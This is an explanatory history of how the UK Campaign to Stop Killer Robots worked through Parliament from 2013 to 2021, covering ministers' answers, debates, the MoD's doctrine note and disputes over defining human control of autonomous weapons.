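# The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in Parliament: debates, questions and briefings

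## The coalition, its parliamentary tools and British policy before the 2013 debates

The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of British charities, campaign groups, academics and technology specialists. It is the British branch of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since 2013, its members have lobbied MPs and peers as well as ministers and diplomats.

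### Who belongs to it and what it wants

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York on 19 October 2012, according to its launch statement (2013). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was its first coordinator. The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013. Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal and policy controls on weapons, had called for a ban a year earlier and organised the London events. The programme included a stunt with a talking robot on Parliament Square, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). A group of British organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Reprieve, the Methodist Church and Quaker Peace and Social Witness, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, asking for a clear British position and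 a treaty.

In 2013 these groups generally appeared as British members of the international campaign, but by September 2020 they had their own steering committee. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) named five organisations on the committee in its evidence to the government's review of foreign and defence policy: Amnesty International UK, Article 36, Drone Wars UK, the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK) and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF UK). Other groups join for particular purposes, as Campaign Against Arms Trade and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament did when they signed a letter that the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) sent that November. The campaign warned in its evidence to the review that individual members might not endorse every point, so a paper by Article 36 or UNA-UK does not necessarily represent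 the view of the whole coalition.

UNA-UK, a charity that presses for British support of the United Nations, hosts the campaign's coordinator. Maiara Folly held the post in late 2020. When the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2024) advertised for a successor in February 2024, it offered £16,800 for at least 48 days' work over the year, funded by the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The duties included building relationships with the main parties and coordinating lobbying ahead of a general election. The budget is small, and staff of the member organisations do much of the work.

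The campaign's demands have become more detailed. At the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) described the demand as a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2020 the UK campaign wanted a treaty that would prohibit systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would require states to keep meaningful human control over all other weapons that use sensors to select targets. *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021) repeated this request and added a domestic one for full transparency about publicly funded university research that could end up in such weapons.

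There are two possible routes to a treaty. One is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework agreement to which states add protocols on particular weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so any determined government can in effect veto a proposal, and they last adopted a protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The other is the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and none can block a resolution alone. A resolution does not itself create a treaty, but it can set up negotiations for one.

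The two forums also affect each other. In October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five to urge the CCW to start negotiating. Three weeks later the CCW's members pledged to develop rules within two years, though Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The UK campaign said in 2020 that it would accept a treaty from the CCW or from a separate process like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. British ministers have preferred the CCW. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty called it "the appropriate forum".

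### What Parliament can get from a minister

In *Parliamentary engagement*, a guide written for the international coalition, Dewaegheneire reminds campaigners that treaties are negotiated by diplomats on instructions from ministers, not by parliament. In Britain, a 2010 Act lets the House of Commons hold up the ratification of a treaty the government has signed, but the Commons cannot make the government start negotiating one. Campaigners working through MPs and peers can therefore mostly obtain an on-the-record explanation from the government.

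A written question is the easiest way to get a statement of government policy. Any backbench MP or peer can put one to a department, a minister replies in writing, and Parliament publishes both. The member can then compare the exact wording with the previous answer. But officials have time to draft carefully, and a member who receives an evasive reply can only ask again. Ministers answer oral questions in the chamber, where other members follow up with supplementary questions that the minister has not seen in advance. In the Lords, several peers can press the same point for some minutes, which makes it harder for the minister to keep to a prepared answer.

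An adjournment debate gives one MP about half an hour at the end of the day's business in the Commons. The MP sets out a case and a minister has to reply, usually at more length than when answering a question. The House does not vote on the subject.

Two other tools involve legislation. Under the ten minute rule, a backbencher has ten minutes to argue for permission to introduce a bill, and one opponent may speak against it for the same length of time. No minister has to respond. Because the government controls most of the time for a bill's later stages, very few of these bills become law without its support, and members mainly use them to put a proposal and a draft text before the House. A probing amendment is a change that a member proposes to a bill the government wants to pass. The minister explains why the government will or will not accept the amendment, and the member normally withdraws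 it. Members use probing amendments because the minister needs the bill and must respond to specific wording.

Select committees can examine a subject in more depth, taking evidence from ministers, officials, companies and campaigners over several months before publishing a report. By convention, the government replies in writing within about two months. Ministers may reject every recommendation, but they have to give reasons. All-party parliamentary groups can host briefings or roundtables for interested members and outside experts, but they lack the committees' formal standing, and ministers can ignore them. The parliamentary network that the UK campaign set up in 2021 is even more informal.

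Of these tools, only legislation binds the government. A ten minute rule bill or an amendment would do so if both Houses passed it and it became law. A minister's answer, speech in an adjournment debate or reply to a committee states policy, which a later minister can drop without breaking any law. Such statements still carry some weight, because ministers have a duty not to mislead Parliament. Departments also tend to repeat their wording once they have settled on it, so campaigners can ask what it means and notice when it changes.

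### Drones, automatic guns and autonomous weapons

Much of the argument in Parliament has been about what counts as an autonomous weapon. States had no agreed definition until September 2026, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

A remotely piloted drone is easier to distinguish from a fully autonomous weapon, because a pilot flies it from the ground and the crew decides when to fire. British forces flew one such armed drone, the Reaper, over Afghanistan. By October 2012 Reaper crews had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs, and the government told MPs that every use of a weapon depended on commands from the crew.

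Read literally, the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon covers automatic defensive systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, and C-RAM, a land-based relative that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. In automatic mode, they detect an incoming object and fire at it without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. In practice, their narrow task sets them apart. The gun defends a known place against objects that look like very little else, and its crew decides when to switch the automatic mode on and off. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) similarly describes the case for their legality as resting on the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and for how long they work. The worry is that if such a system could roam, had a longer mission and attacked targets that resemble civilian objects, its operator would know much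 less about what it would hit.

Article 36 proposed meaningful human control as the standard for deciding when that has gone too far. It set three requirements and left room for more:

- **Information.** The operator and those who plan the attack need to know about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there both immediately and later.
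- **Action.** A person has to take a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

The requirements apply to each individual attack. Otherwise, because somebody always sets some of the terms on which a weapon operates, a government could count choosing the area and launching the weapon as human control, then let the machine find and strike targets for days. The law also requires judgements that depend on the moment, such as who is near the target and whether the likely civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. A commander who approves a mission in the morning cannot make those judgements about a vehicle that the system finds in the afternoon. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but said that control stops being meaningful once a system carries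 out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration. It did not define where one attack ends and the next begins, which matters for a weapon that circles an area for hours.

### Joint Doctrine Note 2/11

Apart from ministers' statements, the main public source on British thinking in early 2013 was the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), also called Joint Doctrine Note 2/11. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, Shields explained that such notes go through less rigorous staff review than formally endorsed doctrine so that they can appear quickly. The drafters wrote in the preface that the note did not describe a consensus. It is good evidence of what military planners thought they could defend in 2011, but weaker evidence of settled government policy.

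Its discussion of attack starts with a case that raises no new legal problem. An unmanned aircraft searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds, and a person then authorises the strike. The drafters wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" for the aircraft to fire based on its own sensors or shared information, without a person's authorisation. They added that this "would be entirely legal" if the ministry could show that the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that the attack met the rules of engagement.

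The paper said that telling civilians from combatants and weighing civilian harm against military advantage would be difficult for a machine, because both require judgement in ambiguous situations. A machine would probably need some form of artificial intelligence to do this, which most available estimates put five to fifteen years away. Where targets were easy to distinguish and the surroundings were uncluttered, the paper said a degree of autonomous operation was probably already possible, citing data from two existing missiles, Brimstone and ALARM. The same paragraph stated that the ministry "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the chain of command over the weapon.

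These passages are consistent, since one concerns the law and the other concerns plans. Campaigners objected to their combined effect, because the ministry could change its plans at any time and, on the note's interpretation, the law would not prevent the use of autonomous weapons once the technology worked. Article 36 said that the note "leaves the door open" and thought its legal reasoning naive. It argued that no formula determines when civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the law relies on people who make that moral judgement and could have chosen otherwise. Giving the judgement to software would therefore, in its view, change the nature of the law.

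The drafters had also noted a counterargument, that a robot feels no anger or hatred and in theory might fight more lawfully than soldiers do. Article 36 did not claim that people behave better than machines would, and a reader who cares only about the number of unlawful deaths may find its argument from moral agency unpersuasive. The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss, because the drafters largely conceded it. They held the last person to order a specific activity legally responsible, but admitted that this assumes a system will behave predictably after the order, and that predictability is likely to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex. For long missions in complex settings, they expected the legally responsible person to have to supervise the system to some degree throughout.

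The note's definitions left a second loophole. The note reserved the word "autonomous" for a system with a human level of situational understanding, able to grasp the intent behind its orders. Anything that followed rules, however complex, was "automated". By this definition, no aircraft in service or development was autonomous, and an aircraft that chose and attacked its own targets by following programmed rules would not be either. A promise to avoid "autonomous" weapons in this sense would rule out very little. The 2011 disclaimer avoided this problem because it referred to human intervention. The note also used its terms inconsistently, describing C-RAM as fully automated in one passage and as an autonomous weapon system in another.

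The ministry's note said that Britain "must establish quickly a clear policy" on acceptable machine behaviour, and noted that a significant body of scientific opinion already favoured a ban. According to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, the ministry was uncomfortable with press coverage of the note's ethical passages and took the document off its website for six months. The note was back in circulation by March 2013, when ministers began assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

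## The Lords question and the Commons debate of 2013

On 6 and 7 March 2013 Hansard, the official record of Parliament, published three written answers on autonomous weapons. Martin Caton, a Labour MP, had asked the Foreign Secretary to call for an international ban. Alistair Burt, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied that existing international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons", so the government had no plans to call for a ban. Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, gave the other two answers to Lord Harris of Haringey, a Labour peer. He said that Britain had not discussed the use of fully autonomous weapons within NATO or with the United States. He also said that the Ministry of Defence funded no research into them, and that "no planned offensive systems are to have the capability" to attack targets without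 a person involved in the command decision.

Article 36 welcomed that last sentence and read "are to have" as a sign of a policy barrier, not just a report that nobody was planning such a weapon. The wording allows that reading, but "planned" limits the promise to the plans in place at the time, and "offensive" excludes the automatic guns that defend ships.

### Lord Harris's question on 26 March

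Lord Harris raised the subject again in the chamber, in a short exchange that Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records in full. He declared an interest as an adviser to Lockheed Martin, though not on its defence business, and asked what the policy was on deploying autonomous weapon systems. Lord Astor said that Britain had no such systems, and that they did not yet exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all". He added that a few naval defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but naval personnel would always help set the parameters.

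Lord Harris then asked about Mantis, an unmanned aircraft that its maker, BAE Systems, advertised as able to "think for itself". Lord Astor said that the ministry had jointly funded a demonstrator in 2008, which flew in 2009, but that the ministry was no longer involved. He added that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that operate without human intervention.

Lord West of Spithead, a retired admiral, saw "considerable merit" in autonomous defences against missiles, aircraft and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them. Lord Astor did not say whether it had, but explained the difference between automatic and fully autonomous systems. An automatic system, he said, reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, like a car's automatic gearbox. A fully autonomous one would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions based on complex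 surroundings, and its results might not be fully predictable. He then promised that the operation of weapons systems "will always—always—be under human control".

"Always" has no time limit, unlike the "currently" he had used minutes earlier. Since he was answering a supplementary question, he may have gone further than his officials intended, but Burt repeated the promise in June.

Lord Rosser suggested a published code on when and how Britain uses unmanned aircraft, and the minister, Lord Astor, said he would take the idea back to his department. Lord Hylton asked whether the arms trade treaty, then under negotiation, covered unmanned weapons and whether they might spread. Lord Astor did not know whether the treaty covered them and offered to write, but he thought they were unlikely to spread. Lord Tanlaw cited the first law of robotics, the science-fiction rule that a robot may not harm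 a human, and warned of malfunctions. Lord Astor replied that Britain complied with its legal obligations, but he did not address malfunctions.

There is no evidence that campaigners prompted Lord Harris's question. Neither Hansard nor Article 36's discussion of the exchange mentions any earlier contact with him. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* names Lord West as one of the "new allies" who came forward at its parliamentary briefing four weeks later.

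### The launch briefing and Article 36's paper

The all-party parliamentary group on weapons and the protection of civilians hosted that briefing on 23 April, and Caton chaired it, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013). Lord West told the meeting that he found the idea of artificial intelligence choosing targets and delivering weapons "quite abhorrent" and wanted it made illegal worldwide. Lord Harris said that "the human element is key". Both peers had questioned the minister in March and were now publicly sympathetic to the campaign. Lord West's view was compatible with the automatic missile defences he had wanted in March, but a treaty would need a definition that distinguished those defences from the weapons he wanted banned.

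Article 36 published its paper on British policy to coincide with the launch. It reasoned that if weapons will always be under human control, as Lord Astor had promised, Britain has permanently ruled out fully autonomous ones. But it concluded that the ministry's 2011 doctrine note called this promise into question, because the note treated an attack without human authorisation as potentially lawful. If the law did not prevent such attacks, only the promise did, and Lord Astor had not defined human control.

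Article 36 argued that the ministry must already need a definition of sufficient human control. British officials review the legality of each new weapon in private. If a weapon has to be under human control to pass, it is hard to see how they can review it properly without knowing how much control is enough. The organisation also wanted ministers to tell arms companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with British policy. It noted that in September 2012 the government had declined to commit to informing Parliament before deploying such weapons.

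Article 36 argued that ministers should support a treaty whatever they thought of existing law. If they thought the law already ruled out these weapons, they should say so and support a treaty that made the rule explicit. If they thought it did not, that was a further reason to have a treaty. The first argument is hard to answer, though a minister could worry that a loosely drafted treaty would also prohibit missile defences. The second will persuade only people who already want a prohibition, because a government that expects some autonomous weapons to be both lawful and useful would see the gap in the law as a reason not to change it.

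### The Heyns report and the British statement in Geneva

Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, gave the campaign its next opportunity with his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He called the weapons "lethal autonomous robotics" and defined them in almost the same words as the campaign. He doubted that programmers could make them comply with the law. He also objected that robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings" (quoted in UNA-UK's *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots*), an objection that better software would not remove.

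Heyns proposed that each state adopt a national moratorium until there was an international framework. The moratorium would cover at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. Campaign members gave Heyns input while he was writing, according to Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013).

He presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May. Chris Lomax, the British delegate, said that other forums were better suited to the subject, that existing law was sufficient, and that Britain had no plans "to call for or to support" a ban. The same day, in *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" to declare the rules sufficient when neither the public nor Parliament had debated the weapons.

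### Nia Griffith's adjournment debate

The Commons debated them 18 days later, on the night of 17 June. Nia Griffith, the Labour MP for Llanelli and vice-chair of the all-party group that had hosted the April briefing, secured the half-hour adjournment debate. Campaigners were much more closely involved in the debate than in the Lords exchange. Article 36's *Media Advisory* (2013) publicised it in advance, listed Griffith's office alongside Article 36 staff as press contacts, and offered interviews with her, Nash and the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

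Griffith's speech also resembles Article 36's statement of 30 May. Article 36 had quoted two of Lord Astor's promises and said they "could form the basis of a strong policy" but needed clarification. Griffith quoted the same two promises and said they "could form the positive basis of a strong policy", again subject to clarification. She very probably worked from Article 36's material. It is not known who first suggested the debate.

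According to Hansard (2013), Griffith argued that autonomous weapons would be a revolution rather than an upgrade, because a machine would make the decision to kill. She said it was unclear who would answer for an unlawful death if no human made that decision. She added that states that risked no soldiers might go to war more readily or kill "troublemakers" outside any war, and that an enemy might hack the machines. She cited Taranis, a British prototype combat drone that could search for and locate enemies autonomously, as a sign that the technology was near.

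Two other backbenchers intervened. Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, feared that rich countries would win quick victories over poor ones and leave lasting resentment. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat whose party was then in government, asked whether an explicit ban was the only way forward. Griffith replied more cautiously that nations first had to be clear about what they would be banning. She said a ban could come through the CCW, which states had used to ban blinding lasers before anyone deployed them, or through a separate process like the one that had banned cluster munitions.

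Her four requests to the government were the four recommendations of the Heyns report. She had sent Burt her speech that afternoon so he could prepare replies.

He refused a national moratorium, saying that Britain had "no plans at present" to develop the weapons but did "not intend to formalise that". He said that Britain was ready to take part in international debate and that the CCW seemed the right place for it. He did not commit the government to the expert panel that Heyns wanted the UN's human rights chief to convene. His response was still friendlier than the statement in Geneva, where Lomax had referred only to "other fora".

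Burt promised to place in the Commons library the policy on how officials conduct weapons reviews, which would give MPs the procedure but not the findings on any weapon. He repeatedly gave assurances about humanitarian law, but did not specifically address Griffith's request for a similar commitment on human rights law, which matters most for killings outside armed conflict.

Munt asked what would stop British companies from developing such weapons for export. Burt said the law would prevent anyone from developing them and that they would not meet the export criteria. He cited no specific rule against them, so his answer depended on his claim that existing law already prohibited the weapons.

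### The dispute over support for a moratorium

Griffith said that many states had pledged support in Geneva for a moratorium and that Britain alone had opposed one. Burt replied that support was "far less" than she had indicated, that many states had expressed no view, and that French and American attitudes were very similar to Britain's.

The statements that Wareham transcribed from the UN's video recordings support Burt on the numbers. Cuba and Sierra Leone clearly endorsed a moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the use of the weapons. Its delegate, who also spoke for the 56-member Organization of the Islamic Conference, said that states "should establish national moratoria", but she was apparently summarising Heyns, and went on to ask him whether moratoria would be enough. It is hard to reach a large number without counting that sentence as an endorsement from 56 governments.

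Britain was isolated, but on a narrower point than Griffith described. Lomax had rejected a ban but not mentioned a moratorium. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) nevertheless described Britain as the only state to oppose "a moratorium or a ban", and Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) makes a similar claim. By July, Wareham wrote only that Britain was alone in openly opposing a ban. Griffith therefore went beyond the transcript, although Burt's refusal that night proved her right about the policy. She also told MPs that every state except Britain had agreed on the need for further debate, but by the campaign's own account nobody had opposed further debate.

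Burt's comparison with allies is partly accurate. Neither France nor the United States endorsed a moratorium, and both wanted to move the discussion elsewhere. But France also said that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire, and referred to "any normative work which may arise" from talks in the CCW. Unlike Britain, neither country announced in advance that it would not support a ban.

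Griffith's American example was weaker. She told the Commons that the United States had committed itself to a five-year moratorium, and Nia Griffith MP's *MP calls for ban on Killer Robots* calls the commitment "statutory". It was a Defense Department directive, not a statute. As Human Rights Watch (2013) described it, for up to ten years the department could generally develop or use fully autonomous systems only for non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the policy. Human Rights Watch still considered this, in effect, the world's first moratorium. Because it could be waived, the directive was similar to Burt's "restrictive policy", except that the Americans had put theirs in writing and specified who could waive it.

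### Whether existing law already prohibits the weapons

Griffith had said that robots "may never" meet the requirements of humanitarian law. Burt went further: "She is absolutely correct; they will not." He said existing law should therefore prevent their development. Article 36 saw this as a much stronger barrier than Lomax's position in Geneva that the law could regulate the weapons. But in the same speech Burt called the Geneva Conventions robust enough "to regulate the development and use of these weapon systems". He ended by reserving the right to develop and use technology "as it evolves", within the law, to avoid denying the armed forces legitimate and effective capabilities.

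UNA-UK's *Parliamentary debate* (2013) identifies the contradiction. "No plans at present" appears to leave open a future British weapon, yet a weapon that will never comply with the law could never be lawful. Article 36 added that if the government was so sure, it should find it easy to formalise its position, and that Burt had given no reason against a moratorium except his doubt that other states supported one. This was slightly unfair, because his point about future capabilities was also a reason, though it does not fit with "will not".

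Read most charitably, Burt's prediction was conditional. Britain was not building autonomous weapons because none that could be built in 2013 would pass the legal test. If one later passed, it would be lawful and Britain might want it. On this view, a moratorium is unnecessary until a weapon passes the test and harmful after that. This matches the reasoning in the 2011 doctrine note. It also fits a later letter in which Burt, according to Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*, stressed that the government did not intend to rule out developing such technology.

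This makes most of the speech consistent, but "they will not" then means only "they do not yet", so the sentence campaigners had welcomed most no longer rules anything out permanently. Burt's words support this weaker meaning, because he twice described British policy as more restrictive than the law required. If the law already prohibited autonomous weapons, a decision not to build them would not go beyond it.

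The conditional reading also doesn't explain Burt's other promise, which he repeated, that British weapons would always be under human control as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability. He presented this as policy, so it should apply even to an autonomous weapon that passed every legal test. He could have meant that Britain would adopt new technology only if people stayed in control of it, but he did not say so, and he mentioned the uncertain future immediately after the areas where policy was stricter than law.

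His argument about capabilities is also weaker against Heyns's proposal of national moratoria, since Britain could have lifted its own if circumstances changed. But lifting it would have hurt the government politically, and even Human Rights Watch conceded that self-restraint is hard to sustain if other countries deploy the weapons. The campaign saw this as a reason for a treaty, which Burt had also declined to support.

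### Setting the parameters as human control

Flynn recalled a meeting in Parliament at which a peer with long naval experience, probably Lord West at the April briefing, had described a weapon already in use that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Flynn asked how that differed from a fully autonomous weapon. Burt answered that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He said that a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles without an operator pressing a button each time, whereas autonomous robotics would be "a step beyond that".

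But he defined that further step as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which also describes the ship's defences. The American delegate in Geneva had acknowledged that some existing systems met the basic definition in the Heyns report, and named the Aegis and Patriot missile defences.

Only a machine that chose its own mission or rewrote its own limits would fail Burt's test. No military is likely to order one, and banning it would not affect the weapons that worried Griffith. An autonomous drone would pass, because someone decides what it should look for, where it should search and for how long, and then launches it. Article 36 had made this objection two months earlier, writing that setting parameters alone was "clearly not sufficient human control".

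Lord Astor's answer to Lord West in March contains the beginnings of a better test, in which parameters count as control to the extent that they make the result predictable. An automatic system reacts to limited stimuli in the same way each time, so the person who sets it can foresee what it will hit. That is true of a ship's gun such as Phalanx. But someone who tells a drone to attack armoured vehicles somewhere in a province over the next two days can't foresee which vehicles it will hit or which houses will be nearby. The test would explain why Phalanx is acceptable and a roaming weapon may not be. Neither minister said how predictable the result had to be, or mentioned limits on area or time.

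Burt offered a second standard when he discussed the meaning of human control. He said that every target would be "positively identified" as a lawful one, and that the choice of targets would be subject to a suitable degree of command authority. This standard would rule out a ship's gun in automatic mode if a person has to identify each target, but it might allow an autonomous drone if a machine may do so. In April, a defence ministry spokesperson had told journalists that with Phalanx a human operator "oversees the entire engagement", which is much more than setting the parameters beforehand.

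The government nevertheless kept using Burt's formula. In November 2014, Lord Astor cited the speech as the government's policy. In December 2016, a peer asked what level of human control the law required. According to the text on Parallel Parliament, Earl Howe, by then the defence minister in the Lords, began his reply by repeating that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had no intention of developing them.

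## From the 2015 roundtable to the Armed Forces Bill amendment of 2021

Lord Astor's written answer of November 2014 responded to a peer who had asked whether the government had a definition of meaningful human involvement in drone operations. He pointed back to Burt's speech and, according to the text on Parallel Parliament, called meaningful human control "an emergent concept" that Britain was still working to define. He said that in British operations a person assessed every target and authorised every release of weapons. People also acquired the targets, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, which still needed a person to authorise the release.

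This was more specific than anything ministers had said in 2013, but it described current operations and contained no commitment about future ones. It also did not define "authorise". When Phalanx runs in automatic mode, the crew's only act of authorisation may be switching that mode on, in which case it is hard to see how a person has assessed each incoming missile.

### The roundtable of 25 March 2015

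Four months later, the all-party group on weapons and the protection of civilians held an hour-long meeting in Portcullis House, an office building for MPs, with the British delegation to the CCW ahead of expert talks in Geneva that April. Parliamentarians, Article 36 and UNA-UK also took part, so campaigners could question the delegation. Article 36, a campaigning organisation, wrote the discussion paper because it was the group's secretariat.

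Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015) bases its requests on four official statements from 2011 to 2014. Article 36 reasoned that if British weapons would always be under human control, Britain could endorse "meaningful human control over individual attacks" without changing its policy. If Britain had renounced fully autonomous weapons, it argued, the country should support a treaty that stopped everyone else from building them. The organisation also wanted the delegation to explain in Geneva why the exceptions in Lord Astor's answer were acceptable, and how British forces limit the area and duration of an attack.

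Its most searching question was about what happens after a person has authorised a release. Article 36 asked whether the weapon might then:

- select a specific object within a target that a human operator had set;
- determine for itself what target to strike; or
- have even more scope for action than that.

Its example was a commander who chooses a group of military vehicles as the objective and lets the weapon aim its warheads at particular vehicles. A government could accept this fairly easily, since a person has chosen the group. The campaign would call a weapon that chose its own target autonomous, but a minister could still truthfully say that a human had authorised its release.

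According to Article 36's *Roundtable on UK position on autonomous weapons systems* (2015), everyone at the meeting broadly agreed on the need for meaningful human control. They also roughly agreed that it requires an operator who knows the law and the context, and who thinks before taking a deliberate action. The UK delegation asked for a definition, and others replied that it could be more productive for states to endorse the principle first. The delegation's request was reasonable, given Britain's own missile defences, but agreeing a definition in the CCW could take years.

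The participants saw some benefit in collecting Britain's scattered statements in one place. The officials repeated that Britain had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans to develop or acquire them, and stressed the value of legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 mentions no answer to its question about what a weapon may do after release. This is the secretariat's account, so the officials may have thought they were agreeing to less than it suggests.

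A year later Britain had still "stopped short of embracing" meaningful human control, according to Article 36's *Invitation and media advisory* (2016). The advisory announced a panel at Westminster on 20 April 2016 with Griffith (by then chair of the all-party group), Nash, Sharkey and two other academics. At talks in Geneva the week before the panel, the British delegation had tried to define lethal autonomous weapons as ones with "higher level intent".

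### The definition and the Lords AI committee

That phrase came from the Ministry of Defence's narrow definition of autonomy. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, reported that this definition set a much higher threshold than most other governments used. The committee warned of an "ill-considered drift" into increasingly autonomous weapons, and of "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*. It wanted Britain to adopt the same definition as other governments, or a similar one.

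Clement-Jones later reviewed the government's replies in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate*. In June 2018 the ministry said it had no plans to change its definition. In 2020 the government said that states had not agreed on a common definition, so it had none to align with. In February 2021 it said that British definitions should not "diverge from our allies" and that it had accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy".

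The change was less than the "complete about-turn" Clement-Jones called it, because the government added that NATO's terms covered autonomous systems in general and not lethal autonomous weapons specifically. Ministers' standard assurance was that Britain had no intention of developing "fully autonomous" weapons, but it was still unclear what that ruled out.

### Alyn Smith's bill and Lord Browne's first amendment

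On 16 December 2020 Alyn Smith, the Scottish National Party's foreign affairs spokesperson, used the ten minute rule to introduce the Arms (Exports and Remote Warfare) Bill. According to his speech, in Parallel Parliament's *Arms (Exports and Remote Warfare)* (2020), the bill would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons and create a select committee to approve arms export licences on a minister's recommendation. It would also require the government to update its policy on drones, including the rules of engagement and post-strike assessments. Smith said that with drones there was "still a human finger on the trigger", which artificial intelligence and facial recognition could remove. He wanted a pre-emptive ban and wanted Britain to lead efforts towards a consensus on meaningful human control.

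Smith thanked the clerks, a member of his staff, and nine organisations and programmes for "getting us here today". The nine included Article 36, Drone Wars UK, Amnesty International and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's members therefore helped, though he did not say who first proposed the ban. UNA-UK traced the proposal to a commitment in the party's 2019 manifesto.

Nobody spoke against the bill, and the Commons let Smith introduce it without a vote. Its 12 sponsors all came from the SNP, Plaid Cymru and the Greens. The bill got no further before the session ended, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms (Exports and Remote Warfare) Bill 2019-21*. Smith also put written questions to the Ministry of Defence. Jeremy Quin, a defence minister, told him that Britain had no intention of developing systems that operate "without any human intervention in the weapon command and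 control chain", according to UK Defence Journal's *UK no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons*.

In March 2021 Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer and former Defence Secretary, proposed an amendment to the Overseas Operations Bill, which the government needed to pass. The bill gave service personnel more protection from prosecution over past operations abroad. Browne's amendment would have required a review of how autonomy and artificial intelligence might expose personnel to legal proceedings, and of how the law should change in response. This focus on protecting soldiers kept the amendment relevant to the bill and helps explain why Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff, signed it with Clement-Jones.

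The minister offered Browne a meeting and asked him to withdraw, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not force a vote. The meeting led to months of contact with officials, for which he later thanked her.

### The Integrated Review briefing and the parliamentary network

The government published its Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy five days after that debate. In an accompanying defence paper, the government promised at least £6.6 billion for military research and development over four years, and described a future air force with autonomous aircraft and "swarming drones". General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, had already speculated on television about an army of 120,000 in which 30,000 "might be robots".

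The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded in April with a short briefing, *The Integrated Review and the risk of AI weapons* (2021). It quoted the ministry's earlier statement that it had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention, and asked whether official policy had changed. Neither the spending plans nor Carter's remark showed that it had, since a robot can carry supplies or leave the decision to fire to a person. The campaign was concerned that such machines could be armed and made to operate beyond human control "with relatively little difficulty". It asked the government to oppose all weapons that target people autonomously, work for a treaty, write an ethical code and consult widely on its forthcoming defence AI strategy.

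That summer the campaign set up its parliamentary network. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary champions for action on autonomous weapons* names ten members who agreed to be listed:

| Affiliation given | Members |
|---|---|
| SNP | Alyn Smith MP, Kenny MacAskill MP, Kirsten Oswald MP |
| Labour | Darren Jones MP, Mick Whitley MP, Lord Browne of Ladyton |
| Conservative | Baroness Hodgson of Abinger |
| Liberal Democrat | Lord Clement-Jones |
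| Non-affiliated | Lord Desai |
| Church of England | The Bishop of Oxford |

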